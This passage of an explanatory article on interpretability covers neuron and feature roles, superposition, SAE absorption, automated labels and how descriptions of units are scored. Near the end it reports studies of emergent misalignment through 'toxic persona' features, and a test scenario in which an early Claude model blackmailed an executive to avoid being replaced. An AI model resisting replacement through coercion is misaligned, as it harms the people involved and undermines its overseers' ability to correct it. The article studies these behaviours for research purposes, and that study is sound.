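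Cammarata has since changed position and now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, according to 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on Cammarata's essay. The report says the neuron also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames and to the spreading jets of a fireboat, while round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. On this account, the whiskers came from the method, because cats and dogs are so common in the training photographs that an image made to activate a neuron tends to pick up fur and whiskers. Cammarata's team reduced this effect by keeping the activations from artificial images close to those that real photographs produce. Cammarata also checked the neuron's connections to earlier and later neurons, according to another Chinese report, DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026).

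If the new reading is right, 4e:55 has one role, and the cats and cars are only examples of it. A discussion of *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives a similar case. A unit whose activation rises both when a physical system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix would look polysemantic to anyone who has never heard of entropy, which increases in both cases.

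V shapes are common, though, and it is less obvious how cat legs fit this explanation. Olah and colleagues tested a similar claim about the curve detectors in an earlier layer of the same model. They drew artificial curves with different angles and curvatures and checked that each neuron fired only near its expected angle. They also rotated photographs and found that as one detector's activation fell, the next one's rose. If 4e:55 detects V shapes, plain drawings of a V should activate it strongly without any fur or metal, and a cat photographed so that its face looks round should activate it much less.

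The round shapes matter more to the argument than to the neuron's role, because ReLU sets the activations they produce to zero before later layers receive them, as it does with the Trump neuron's negative activations.

### The car circuit

A second example from *Zoom In* was more important for the theory because it seemed to show packing happen between one layer and the next. InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars. In the next layer, the car signal appeared to spread over a set of neurons that detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it.

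A later neuron could easily recover a concept stored across neurons that mainly represent something else. Suppose a car activates three dog neurons at strength 1, while each kind of dog activates only one of them at that strength. A later neuron that adds up the three and subtracts 2 gets 1 for a car and −1 for a dog, so after ReLU it fires only for cars. But storing the concept this way is useful only if some later neuron actually uses the combination.

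Cammarata now says that none does. In the new account that 高 describes, the "dog" neurons detect things that face the camera directly and look the same on both sides. A car that faces the camera activates them for the same reason that a dog does. The artificial images made for these neurons were full of dogs because the training set has far more dogs than cars. The neurons pass the information that something is facing forward to the circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata's team based this account on ablations and on tracing gradients through the network.

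I would give this more weight than the reinterpretation of 4e:55, because superposition is harder to support when nothing later in the network uses the signal than when a neuron is given a new label.

Cammarata also says that this was the only circuit of its kind the team ever showed, and no one seems to have published a second. Losing its best example doesn't refute the superposition hypothesis, however. DeepTech深科技 points out that superposition has other theoretical and experimental support, and the toy networks show that it can happen.

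### Growth

Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as an alternative to packing, in which a neuron starts by responding to one pattern and then picks up related ones, each of which can lead to more. For example, one neuron spread from "iy" to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, although "iy" and "do it yourself" share neither spelling nor meaning.

In one illustrative story, a neuron first responds to rapeseed flowers, then to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli. Someone who saw only the responses to rapeseed and broccoli might think the combination arbitrary, or might explain it by the plants' shared genus, which plays no part in the story. Because a plausible link is easy to find after the fact, researchers need evidence for the intermediate steps.

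The main evidence from image models comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers who first studied its last layer could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with more modern design features, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the modern design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. Cammarata then trained this improved network at sizes spanning a 300-fold range, but claims only that it is "broadly legible" at every size. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific kinds.

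The comparison at equal size is hard to explain by packing. If a shortage of neurons had made the old last layer unreadable, a network of the same size trained on the same photographs should have had much the same problem. Packing could still explain the difference, because networks with similar numbers of weights can have different numbers of neurons in a given layer, or because residual connections may free the last layer from carrying information that it previously had to carry.

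The original design still produced messy deep layers when Cammarata retrained it. Cammarata followed the neurons that were hardest to interpret, found them "overgrowing" into neighboring territory, and concluded that the design had trouble learning in its later layers. So neurons that grow step by step can still be hard to label, and a network made up entirely of them wouldn't necessarily be easy to interpret.

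The broader neurons in small networks are hard to interpret because both theories could explain them. Growth predicts that similar cars will be grouped together, but toy networks with limited capacity also merge concepts that usually occur together. The two theories differ more clearly on rare, unrelated concepts. Packing predicts that small networks will combine some of these in one neuron, but Cammarata reports that they don't.

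In a more extreme test, Cammarata cut 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. This layer contains the curve detectors, and no residual connection lets information bypass it. According to 高, all ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for different angles, and two others responded to round shapes.

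This is a weaker test of superposition than a 48-fold cut suggests. In the toy model, sharing neurons helps when concepts are rare. Curves appear in almost every photograph, though not at every point in it, so the theory may predict broad, readable neurons in this layer too. Shrinking a late layer would be more informative because the concepts there are rarer, such as fireboats and particular breeds of dog.

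### What a unit's training history can show

Copies of the model saved during training could help show whether the Colorado neuron's response to tornadoes grew out of its response to Colorado or the network packed the two together. If it grew through spelling, the neuron should respond to other words that end in "ado", such as "avocado" or "bravado", before or while it starts to respond to "tornado". If it grew through geography, the neuron should respond earlier to things like storms on the Great Plains. If the network packed the two together, the response to tornadoes could appear without any of these related responses.

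The superposition explanation is less specific about when secondary uses appear. Elhage and colleagues left open whether networks use superposition from early in training or only later, as they run out of room. Their toy networks changed in sudden jumps, in which concepts swapped places and the loss dropped. A secondary use that appears suddenly might therefore be a sign of superposition, but one that grew gradually would look just as sudden if the intermediate steps fell between two saved copies of the network.

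Cammarata says the growth explanation has held up in every case examined so far. The idea goes back to a little-noticed part of the 2021 study of CLIP that described the Donald Trump neuron, but Cammarata had not yet watched neurons develop during training. In a stricter test, someone would write down the expected intermediate steps from the finished neuron alone, then check them against copies of the network saved during training.

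Units can also change roles completely. An older project from MIT's CSAIL lab labeled units in image models at different stages of training. As one model learned from scratch, units that had detected visually simple things, such as roads, came to detect more complex ones, such as cars. When researchers retrained another model for a new task, a unit that had detected dogs came to detect waterfalls. A unit's first role may therefore not remain its main one, or even persist as a secondary use.

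The most detailed histories so far are of SAE features. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, studied two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at seven points in training. At each point they trained a new SAE on each of four layers. They matched features between consecutive points if their activations on the same 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

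The researchers concentrated on features that stayed matched through at least four of the six points after the start of training, 51 in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one. After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, 73% of these features already existed in the smaller model and 59% in the larger one, although the smaller model's predictions were still poor. By then, the features already responded to close to the same things as they would at the end of training, but their directions started out almost unrelated to the final ones and took most of the rest of training to settle.

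Stecher and colleagues then tested how the features affected predictions. Removing all 51 from the smaller model raised its loss by 0.90, while removing a similar number of equally broad but less stable features raised it by 0.57. Keeping the 51 features but resetting their directions to those from step 1,000 raised the loss by 0.96, so the features with their old directions were no more useful to the finished model than missing ones.

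These features had their main roles early on by the input criterion, but they may have acquired them much later by the effect criterion. The later timing is less certain because training may gradually rotate the whole residual stream, with later layers adjusting to match. A feature could then have the same effect throughout training even though its old direction would be useless in the finished model.

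The early settling is also partly a result of selection, because the researchers chose features that kept firing in similar ways. A feature could still grow considerably and count as stable. For example, if a feature fires on 1% of tokens and later spreads to another 1%, at equal strength, its correlation with its earlier self would still be about 0.7.

Rare uses are even harder to see in this study because it excludes any feature that fires on less than 0.5% of tokens, which probably rules out anything like the "do it yourself" neuron. The results offer some indirect support for growth, because in the smaller model, waves of new features tended to come before waves of features becoming broader. But these are counts for whole layers, so they don't show whether any individual feature acquired a second use.

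Features that fire broadly early in training seem more likely to last. In the smaller model, 43% of the features whose firing was most widely spread at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% of those whose firing was most concentrated. Many narrower features that appeared later fired on parts of what the stable ones already covered. This looks more like narrow units developing around broad ones than like narrow units slowly expanding, though neurons could develop differently from SAE features.

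### When the tool creates the pattern

How an SAE divides concepts depends partly on the SAE itself, so a feature's main role can look different from anything in the model. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) describes one such problem, feature absorption, in features for the first letters of words. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" can fail to fire on particular words that start with S because more specific features fire on those words instead.

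An invented example shows why an SAE would do this. Suppose the model represents the word "short" as s + t, where s is a direction for "starts with S" and t is a direction for everything else about the word. Both have length 1, and they are at right angles. An SAE with separate features for s and t would activate each at 1, for a total of 2. But it could also learn a single feature that points along s + t and activate it at √2, or about 1.41. Both options reconstruct the word's representation perfectly. Training penalizes total activation, so it favors the single feature, and the "starts with S" feature then does not activate on "short".

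The SAE can do this only if it has a spare feature for "short", so the result depends on the size of its dictionary. Suppose 1,000 words in a sample start with S: "she" (400), "said" (250), "some" (150), surnames such as "Smith" (100), "short" (50) and a few others (50).

| Dictionary | Words with their own feature | Words left for the S feature | Apparent main role | Sensitivity to "starts with S" |
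|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | None | 1,000 | Starts with S | 100% |
| Medium | "she", "said" | 350 | Starts with S, with odd gaps | 35% |
| Large | "she", "said", "some", "short" | 150 | Surnames | 15% |

The model is the same in all three rows. With the large dictionary, two thirds of the feature's remaining firings are on surnames, so someone reading the examples might well call it a surname feature and treat the other 50 words as secondary uses. Measuring specificity wouldn't reveal the mistake, because in every row the feature fires only on words that start with S. Its specificity for that concept is therefore always 100%, and only its sensitivity falls.

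Absorption also gives the specific feature an extra effect. The "short" feature points partly along s (the cosine between them is 0.71), so amplifying it also adds "starts with S" to the residual stream. The SAE created this apparent secondary use by combining two directions that the model keeps separate.

Larger dictionaries can also split a feature. The SAE may learn one feature for words that start with a capital S and another for words that start with a lowercase s, instead of a general feature with gaps. Leask and colleagues (2025) argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no dictionary size gives the one correct set of features. Larger dictionaries captured some information that smaller ones missed, but many of their features were combinations of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany"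 and "famous person". Even for the same 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionary sizes ranging from 512 to 131,072 features.

According to 高, Cammarata found that SAE features from InceptionV1 responded several times more broadly than the model's own neurons. If so, the SAE may have combined things that the network represented separately. But in the early layers of the same model, SAEs also find curve detectors for angles that no single neuron covers.

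A version of this problem also affects the histories from Stecher and colleagues. They trained a separate SAE for each point in training, so some features may have seemed to appear, narrow or die only because the SAEs divided the same material differently. They repeated the analysis with a new random start and with longer SAE training, which should catch some of these cases.

Absorption can't explain a neuron's secondary uses, because neurons exist whether or not anyone trains an SAE. The most direct way to check whether a feature's secondary uses come from the SAE is to train SAEs of several sizes on the same model. If a "surnames" feature becomes a "starts with S" feature in a smaller SAE, the "surnames" label describes how the SAE divided up the words at least as much as it describes the model.

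## How are figurative, fictional and lookalike uses told apart from the concept itself?

Most texts about bridges contain the word "bridge", so a unit that fires on them could be responding to the structure, the word, its letters, or anything that connects two sides. To determine which, researchers need sentences that contain some of these but not others.

Unusual firings can come from a second sense of the word, such as a dental bridge. A unit in an early layer may fire on both senses because little context has reached the token's vector by then. Lookalike words can also cause unusual firings, because a tokenizer often splits less common words into pieces, and two unrelated words can start with the same piece.

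Metaphors are harder to interpret. A unit might fire on "a bridge between rich and poor" because it detects the word, or because it detects connections of every kind. It might also represent real bridges and fire here because that helps predict the text that follows, which may say that the figurative bridge has collapsed or needs building. Fiction raises a similar problem. To predict what a liar in a novel will say next, a model needs some representation of lying, and the same representation could be active when the model itself misleads a user.

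### Contrast sets

A contrast set is a group of sentences that differ, as far as possible, only in the respect a researcher wants to test. The table shows a small set for "bridge" and four invented units. Each number is the unit's average activation over 50 sentences of that kind, on a scale where literal bridges score 10.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Concept unit | Word unit | Letter unit | Connection unit |
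|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal, usual word | The city paid for a new bridge over the river. | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Literal, without the word | The city paid for a new viaduct over the river. | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Figurative | The city paid for a new bridge between rich and poor. | 1 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Another sense | The city paid for a new bridge for her missing tooth. | 0 | 9 | 10 | 5 |
| Spelling lookalike | The city paid for Bridget's new office. | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

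All four units respond similarly to the literal sentences, which are the most common kind in ordinary text about bridges. The viaduct sentences distinguish units that respond to the thing from units that respond to its name, and "Bridget" distinguishes units that respond to the word from units that respond to its letters. The concept unit barely responds to figurative bridges, while the connection unit responds to them almost as strongly as to real ones.

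A unit with two roles, one for structures that cross rivers and one for the word "bridge", could produce much the same results as a connection unit. Sentences about "a new link between rich and poor" would help to distinguish the two, because only the connection unit should fire on them.

An average score of 1 on figurative sentences could mean that the unit fires faintly on all 50 or strongly on five, so it helps to look at the individual activations. Specificity is likewise more informative when examined level by level.

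Many studies rely on texts that convey a concept without its usual word. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* (2026), for example, used only inputs that contained no emotion words. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, and told it never to name the emotion or use a direct synonym.

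But removing a word doesn't remove the words that usually accompany it. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how well these accompanying words identify an emotion, using another researcher's stories about 12 emotions, generated from the same instructions. Barenholtz averaged fixed word vectors, which represent each word by the words it tends to appear with in a large body of text. This method ignores word order and context, but it picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the stories, compared with 8% for random guessing. A unit could therefore pass the same test by responding to typical vocabulary.

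The viaduct sentences also have this weakness, since "city" and "river" often appear near bridges. A control such as "The city paid for a new park by the river" would show whether those words are enough to activate the unit. Pairs whose meaning depends on one small word, such as a road that runs over a river and one that runs along it, are even better.

### The coffee features

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, ran into several of these problems when they tested Anthropic's claims that people can interpret SAE features and use them to steer models. They couldn't access the internals of Anthropic's models, so they used Llama 3.1 8B and a published set of SAEs, one for each of its 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each. A language model had written the feature labels, and more than 150 of them mentioned coffee.

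They compared the labels with what the features fired on in short texts of their own:

| Feature | Automated label | What it fired on |
|---|---|---|
| 9463, layer 18 | Coffee and related terms | "Coffee", "espresso" and similar words, also in German and Japanese |
| 7546, layer 18 | Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | Words after "cup of" or "drank", even "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| 30028, layer 29 | References to coffee | The token "coff", in "coffeeshop" and "coffin" |
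| 6893, layer 18 | "Morocco" and related concepts | The letters "mor", in "Morocco", "morals" and "morsel" |
| 14711, layer 18 | Exposure to hazards or influential experiences | "Exposure" in any sense, including photography |

Feature 9463 comes closest to representing a concept. It activates on both the English and Japanese words for coffee, which share no letters, so it can't be a spelling detector. Ronge and colleagues wrote 16 sentences in four groups, ranging from quantum physics to a cappuccino in a coffeehouse, and the feature's activation rose from each group to the next. Raising its activation changed the model's answer about its favorite drink from a margarita to coffee. None of the 16 sentences was figurative, so they don't show how the feature would respond to a phrase like "wake up and smell the coffee".

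Feature 30028 is the lookalike case. It did not fire on the coffee terms in a paragraph about coffee, because the tokenizer treats "coffee" as a single token there and the feature needs the fragment "coff". To test how the feature affects the output, Ronge and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence in which five people at a funeral lower something. The model normally continued with "coffin", but it wrote "casket" when they turned the feature down. The text still described a burial without using the word that contains those letters, as we would expect if the feature promotes a string of letters. When they turned the feature up far enough, the model named coffee as its favorite drink. A feature that promotes words beginning with "coff" would explain both results, and that role is plausible in layer 29, which is close to the output.

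The steering evidence is weak, though. Ronge and colleagues showed only one continuation for each setting, and the model samples its words partly at random. "Casket" is a common alternative to "coffin", so it might sometimes appear without any steering. Repeating the prompt a hundred times with and without steering would show whether steering makes "casket" more likely.

Raising the "Morocco" feature had a different effect on each prompt. It changed the answer from "Algeria" to "Morocco" when the prompt asked for a country in North Africa. But when the prompt was "My day starts", the model wrote about the morning and did not mention Morocco. Someone who tested only the first prompt would have thought the label was correct.

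Ronge and colleagues judged feature 7546, the drinks feature, too dependent on context to be interpretable under its current label. It might be interpretable as "something that a person is drinking". This label covers the cup of poison as well as the coffee, and it fits the steering results, in which the model gave its favorite drink as a glass of water at one steering strength and as wine and beer at a higher one. A contrast set could test the label by adding "a cup of flour", which uses "a cup of" for something that isn't a drink, "she sipped the espresso", which describes drinking without that phrase, and "he drank in the view", which is figurative.

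In layer 18 alone, five features had labels about coffee or cafés. For each label, Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms that should suit it better than the other four labels, such as "latte art" for café culture. The feature with the matching label responded most strongly on only two of the five lists. So even when a label is right about the general topic, its finer distinctions may not be reliable.

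Ronge and colleagues conclude that automated labels are unreliable and that researchers should pay more attention to what a feature does to the output than to what it seems to represent. Their hand-picked examples support the first claim but don't show how often the labels fail, and they acknowledge that they lacked the resources for a representative sample. They argue, fairly, that a few easily found failures are enough to cause concern in safety-critical uses.

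They also note that a mismatch could come from the feature, the label or the steering. For "coff" and "mor", the label seems to be most of the problem, because a label about spelling would predict both what the features fire on and how they steer. Ronge and colleagues see spelling features as a failure of the method itself, because it was supposed to find human concepts, but some are to be expected because a model has to produce words in pieces. Automated labeling can catch a lookalike when the examples happen to include one, as with a layer 1 feature in the same model whose label mentions both coffee and coffins.

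### Words with more than one meaning

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested second senses on a larger scale, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, as with the "space" where astronauts walk and the "space" between someone's teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the SAE feature with the highest activation on the shared word was the same in both sentences. If features represent meanings, the strongest feature should change when the word's meaning changes and stay the same otherwise.

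These are the results for published SAEs from three models:

| Model | Strongest feature changed when the meaning changed | Strongest feature changed when the meaning stayed the same | Pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 38% | 6% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 32% | 28% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 26% | 52% |

Guessing would classify half of the pairs correctly. In GPT-2 Small, a change in the strongest feature is a good sign that the meaning has changed, but the strongest feature stayed the same in 62% of the pairs with different meanings. In the other two models, it changed almost as often when the meaning stayed the same as when it differed, so it is very weak evidence of the word's sense.

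Gemma may still distinguish the senses, because the test uses only the strongest feature, which, as Minegishi and colleagues point out, may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning. If the strongest feature stands for the word "space" and the next one for astronomy, the SAE has separated the senses but fails the test. The result is better evidence that labels are often too narrow, since a feature named after the sense that dominates its examples will often respond to the word's other senses too.

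Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 Small, and those with larger dictionaries did slightly better. Accuracy rose from 60% with eight times as many features as entries in the model's internal vector to 67% with 64 times as many, then leveled off. From about the sixth of the model's 12 layers, different senses were also more likely to have different strongest features. That fits the idea that context gradually separates the senses, but it is weak evidence by itself. Features that fired at random would almost never match, so they would separate nearly every pair of different senses but classify only half of all pairs correctly.

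### When the figurative use is the main role

For some features, metaphor seems to be the main use and literal meaning the secondary one. The website Neuronpedia, which catalogs SAE features and their automated labels, lists a feature in Gemma 2 2B labeled "metaphorical uses of common nouns". It fires on about one token in 300, and the words it promotes include "metaphor", "analogy" and "metaphorical". If the label is right, firing on a mention of a real bridge would be a secondary use of this feature.

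The unit's role is somewhat unclear from the words it promotes. A unit that promotes "metaphor" may be most useful in text that discusses figurative language, such as literary criticism, and less useful in text that merely uses it. To test this, a contrast set could compare "life is a journey" with "the poet compares life to a journey", and both with a sentence about a literal journey to Rome.

Neuronpedia also lists a feature in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B whose label describes concrete nouns used as metaphors for connecting or enabling, similar to the figurative talk about bridges in the invented example. Three of the words it promotes most are "for" and its Indonesian and Russian equivalents. None of the top words is about metaphor, but "for" could fit the label because English speakers often put it after such nouns, as in "a springboard for reform" or "fuel for the debate". However, the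 scores for these three words are tiny and barely higher than those of unrelated code fragments, so the match may be a coincidence.

### Depicted and actual states

A feature labeled "deception" could represent deception as a topic, a character who is deceiving someone, or deception by the model itself. Researchers can't distinguish these using examples from ordinary text, because the model is only processing that text, so they have to look at what the model does.

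Earlier research had found that further training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-4o on such data, then used the same 44 prompts to compare SAE feature activations before and after training. Any difference therefore had to come from the change in the model. From 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activation had risen most, steered with each one, and kept the ten that most strongly influenced misaligned answers.

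Wang and colleagues call the most effective feature the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to passages that are mostly quotes from morally questionable characters. When they raised it in the original GPT-4o, the model gave harmful answers in the style of a cartoon villain. Lowering it in the misaligned versions made them behave better. Among the models they examined, the change in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned ones from the rest.

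Wang and colleagues interpret the feature as a simulated character with consistent traits. The character can be a person in a story or the one who answers the user, so this interpretation covers both cases. "Villains as a topic" is a poor label because raising the feature made the model answer like a villain instead of just writing about one. "The model is misbehaving" doesn't work either, since the feature also fires when the model reads a villain's lines in someone else's text.

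Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm, including one that fires on sarcasm in reported speech and another that fires on sarcastic fictional characters. Raising the reported-speech feature made the model give more factually wrong answers, while raising the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors. The wrong answers make some sense, because a sarcastic answer not marked as sarcasm is a wrong answer.

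Wang and colleagues selected these features for their effect on conduct, so they are not typical. Plenty of features with "deception" in their labels may only represent the topic. But Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later found similar features in four open models, in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Training on bad examples amplified features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to get around safety training. Raising a single feature in a well-behaved model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they traced these features back to a million web documents, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This suggests that the models' bad conduct draws on what they learned from depictions of it.

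The distinction matters to anyone who wants to use such features to warn of misalignment. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored zero on the misalignment test. This is a useful warning when measured on a fixed set of harmless prompts, but in everyday use the feature could also become more active whenever a user pasted in a scene from a crime novel.

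Sofroniew and colleagues asked the same question about emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal state over stories about it, subtracted the average over the other emotions, and removed patterns that also varied in neutral text. This gave them a direction for each emotion, such as "afraid" or "desperate", which they then tested on conversations.

In eight of these conversations, a suitable reply would express a different emotion from the user's, as when a user says that AI makes them nervous. The emotion readings at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those at the last token before the reply (correlation 0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted its emotional content better (0.87) than those from the user's message (0.59). So the directions track more than the user's feelings or the topic, which is the same at both points.

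In another test, a user says that they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams instead of 1,000, the direction for "terrified" was more active in the later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful. Typical vocabulary can't explain this kind of contrast, and Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test it.

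Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the model has separate directions for its own emotions, using dialogues in which the emotions of a human and an AI assistant varied independently. The direction for the current speaker's emotion was much the same whether the human or the AI was speaking. The other speaker's emotion had its own direction, almost at right angles to the first. When the team replaced the human and the AI with two generic characters, the directions hardly changed. "Claude is afraid" would therefore be the wrong label for the "afraid" direction, which is also active for frightened people in stories.

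These shared directions affect what the assistant does. In one test scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as a company's email assistant, learned that it was about to be replaced, and discovered that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Across several versions of this test, raising the "desperate" direction substantially increased the blackmail rate, and raising the "calm" direction reduced it.

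The team also looked for a direction that stays active while a character has an emotion, even if the character hides it or talks about something else. They trained a classifier on such dialogues, and it chose the correct emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the model may instead store the character's emotion in its record of earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it when needed. If so, a character could still be afraid in a passage where the "afraid" direction is inactive.

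## How is a claim about a unit's main role tested?

An early and unusually thorough test concerned a modest claim: that certain neurons in image models detect curves. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, devoted the first of three articles to it. Olah and colleagues had outlined the case earlier that year in seven arguments. They concern a family of neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1, each of which responds to curves at its own angle, with a radius of about 60 pixels:

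1. When researchers adjust an image to make one of these neurons fire as strongly as possible, the result is reliably a curve.
2. Photographs that make the neuron fire strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Those that make it fire moderately tend to contain imperfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. The neuron fires on drawings of curves near its angle, but not strongly on straight lines or sharp corners.
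4. As a photograph rotates, the neurons fire in turn, and together they cover all 360 degrees.
5. The weights leading into the neuron amount to a recognizable procedure for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that read its output detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. When researchers set all the weights by hand, following their understanding of the procedure, the resulting neurons behave much like the originals.

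Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, later worked out the procedure from the weights and rebuilt it as an artificial network.

The arguments are stronger together because they can go wrong in different ways. Photographs of curves also show whatever objects tend to be curved. Drawings avoid this problem but cover only the shapes that someone thought to draw. Adjusted images can reveal shapes that nobody thought of, but Cammarata now blames them for the whiskers that made a V detector look like a cat detector. The weights don't depend on which images are chosen, so they could reveal a second trigger missing from the photographs. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one, although they didn't understand the role of many smaller weights. They concluded only that any other trigger must be rare or weak.

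None of the seven arguments measures how much the network's answers depend on the curve detectors. The sixth comes closest, since it shows which later neurons use them. The arguments are therefore better evidence of what the curve detectors detect than of how much they affect the network's answers.

Researchers can't do this much work on every neuron in a language model that has hundreds of thousands of them. Instead, one language model usually writes a description of each unit, and another checks it.

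### Predicting activations from a description

The best-known check is simulation, in which a model has to predict a unit's activations from the description alone. It comes from the 2023 OpenAI project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2 XL. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), each description was based on five passages of 64 tokens, with every activation converted to a whole number from 0 to 10 and negative values set to 0. GPT-4 then received the description and some new text, without the activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the simulated ones s:

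r = average of (a − ā)(s − s̄) / (σₐ σₛ)

Here ā and s̄ are the averages, and σₐ and σₛ are the standard deviations.

Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or 0.33%, scored 0.8 or more. A low score can mean that a neuron has no clear main role, but it can also come from a poor description or a poor simulator. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at matching patterns instead of a good description.

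Better descriptions raise the scores. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for the positive and negative poles. For each pole, a model proposed 25 descriptions, and a simulator scored them on 25 passages that the describing model had not seen. Twenty of these passages were those that activated the neuron most, and five were random. The top-scoring descriptions averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for descriptions written by people. Part of that lead may come from choosing the automated descriptions by their simulator scores.

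Simulation can expose a description that names a concept when the neuron responds to a spelling, at least if there is a better description to compare it with. For one neuron in the last layer, a description about stability, reliability and quality scored 0.08, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

Simulation scoring is much worse at exposing descriptions that are too broad. Suppose a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its description is just "the word 'stop'". The research group EleutherAI notes that a simulator could mark "stop" in every context and still achieve a high correlation. The feature fires in most of the test passages, so nearly every "stop" in them follows "don't" or "won't". Choi and colleagues included random passages to penalize broad descriptions, but five random passages will rarely contain "stop".

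Simulation also tests only whether a description predicts when a unit fires. The description of the "John" neuron that never mentions "John" came from this database, and a perfect simulation score would not have revealed the omission. Choi and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons that mattered for a behavior were active at levels below the top examples, so the descriptions might not cover those firings.

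### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo et al., 2024) introduced five more ways to score a description, including detection and fuzzing. In detection, a judge model uses the description to identify which whole passages in a set contain text that the unit fires on. This is easier than predicting the unit's activation on every token, so smaller, cheaper models can do it reliably and on many more passages.

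Detection doesn't check where in a passage the unit fires, so the description "recipes" could get a perfect score for a unit that fires only on commas in recipes. Fuzzing checks this by showing the judge passages with certain tokens marked and asking whether the unit really fires on those tokens. If "flour" and "butter" are marked, a judge given the description "recipes" has no reason to object, but a judge given "commas in recipes" does.

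Both scores depend heavily on which passages are used as examples where the unit does not fire. Almost any description about bridges will separate bridge passages from random ones. A passage about a tunnel under a river is a harder test. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) found that automated descriptions tend to be too broad, and that non-firing passages chosen for their similarity to the firing ones were more effective at proving descriptions wrong. This method is similar to using a contrast set and takes less work, but researchers don't control exactly what varies between the passages.

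A unit can also have several roles even when its description scores highly. *DUNE* reports automated scores of 0.64, 0.79 and 0.93 for three neurons in a small Gemma model that each respond to several kinds of text. The neuron with the 0.93 score responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. A description can score well by listing two uses, or by covering only one that accounts for most of the test passages.

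### Writing new text

Gur-Arieh et al. and the PRISM study tested descriptions by having a language model write new text from them. This would catch the "stop" error, because a model given only the description "the word 'stop'" would write many sentences like "the bus stop is closed", which don't activate the feature.

Testing a unit on written text is a poor way to catch the opposite error, a description that is too narrow. If the invented bridge unit is labeled "physical bridges", the writer produces text about physical bridges, the unit fires on all of it, and the figurative and dental uses are never tested.

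Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested SAE features without using descriptions. A language model read passages that activate a feature and wrote new ones with the same properties. Human raters confirmed that the new passages resembled the originals, but many features with coherent, easily understood examples often failed to fire on them. So a feature with coherent examples can still miss many cases that a reader would expect it to cover. Average sensitivity, meaning how often features fire on the new passages, fell as dictionaries grew. This is what we would expect if specialized features fire in place of general ones in more cases as dictionaries grow, as happens in absorption.

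### Changing the unit

A description can perfectly predict when a unit fires and still be wrong about what the firing is for. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) therefore tested each description as two claims: that the neuron fires on all inputs that refer to a concept and on no others, and that the neuron carries the concept to the output.

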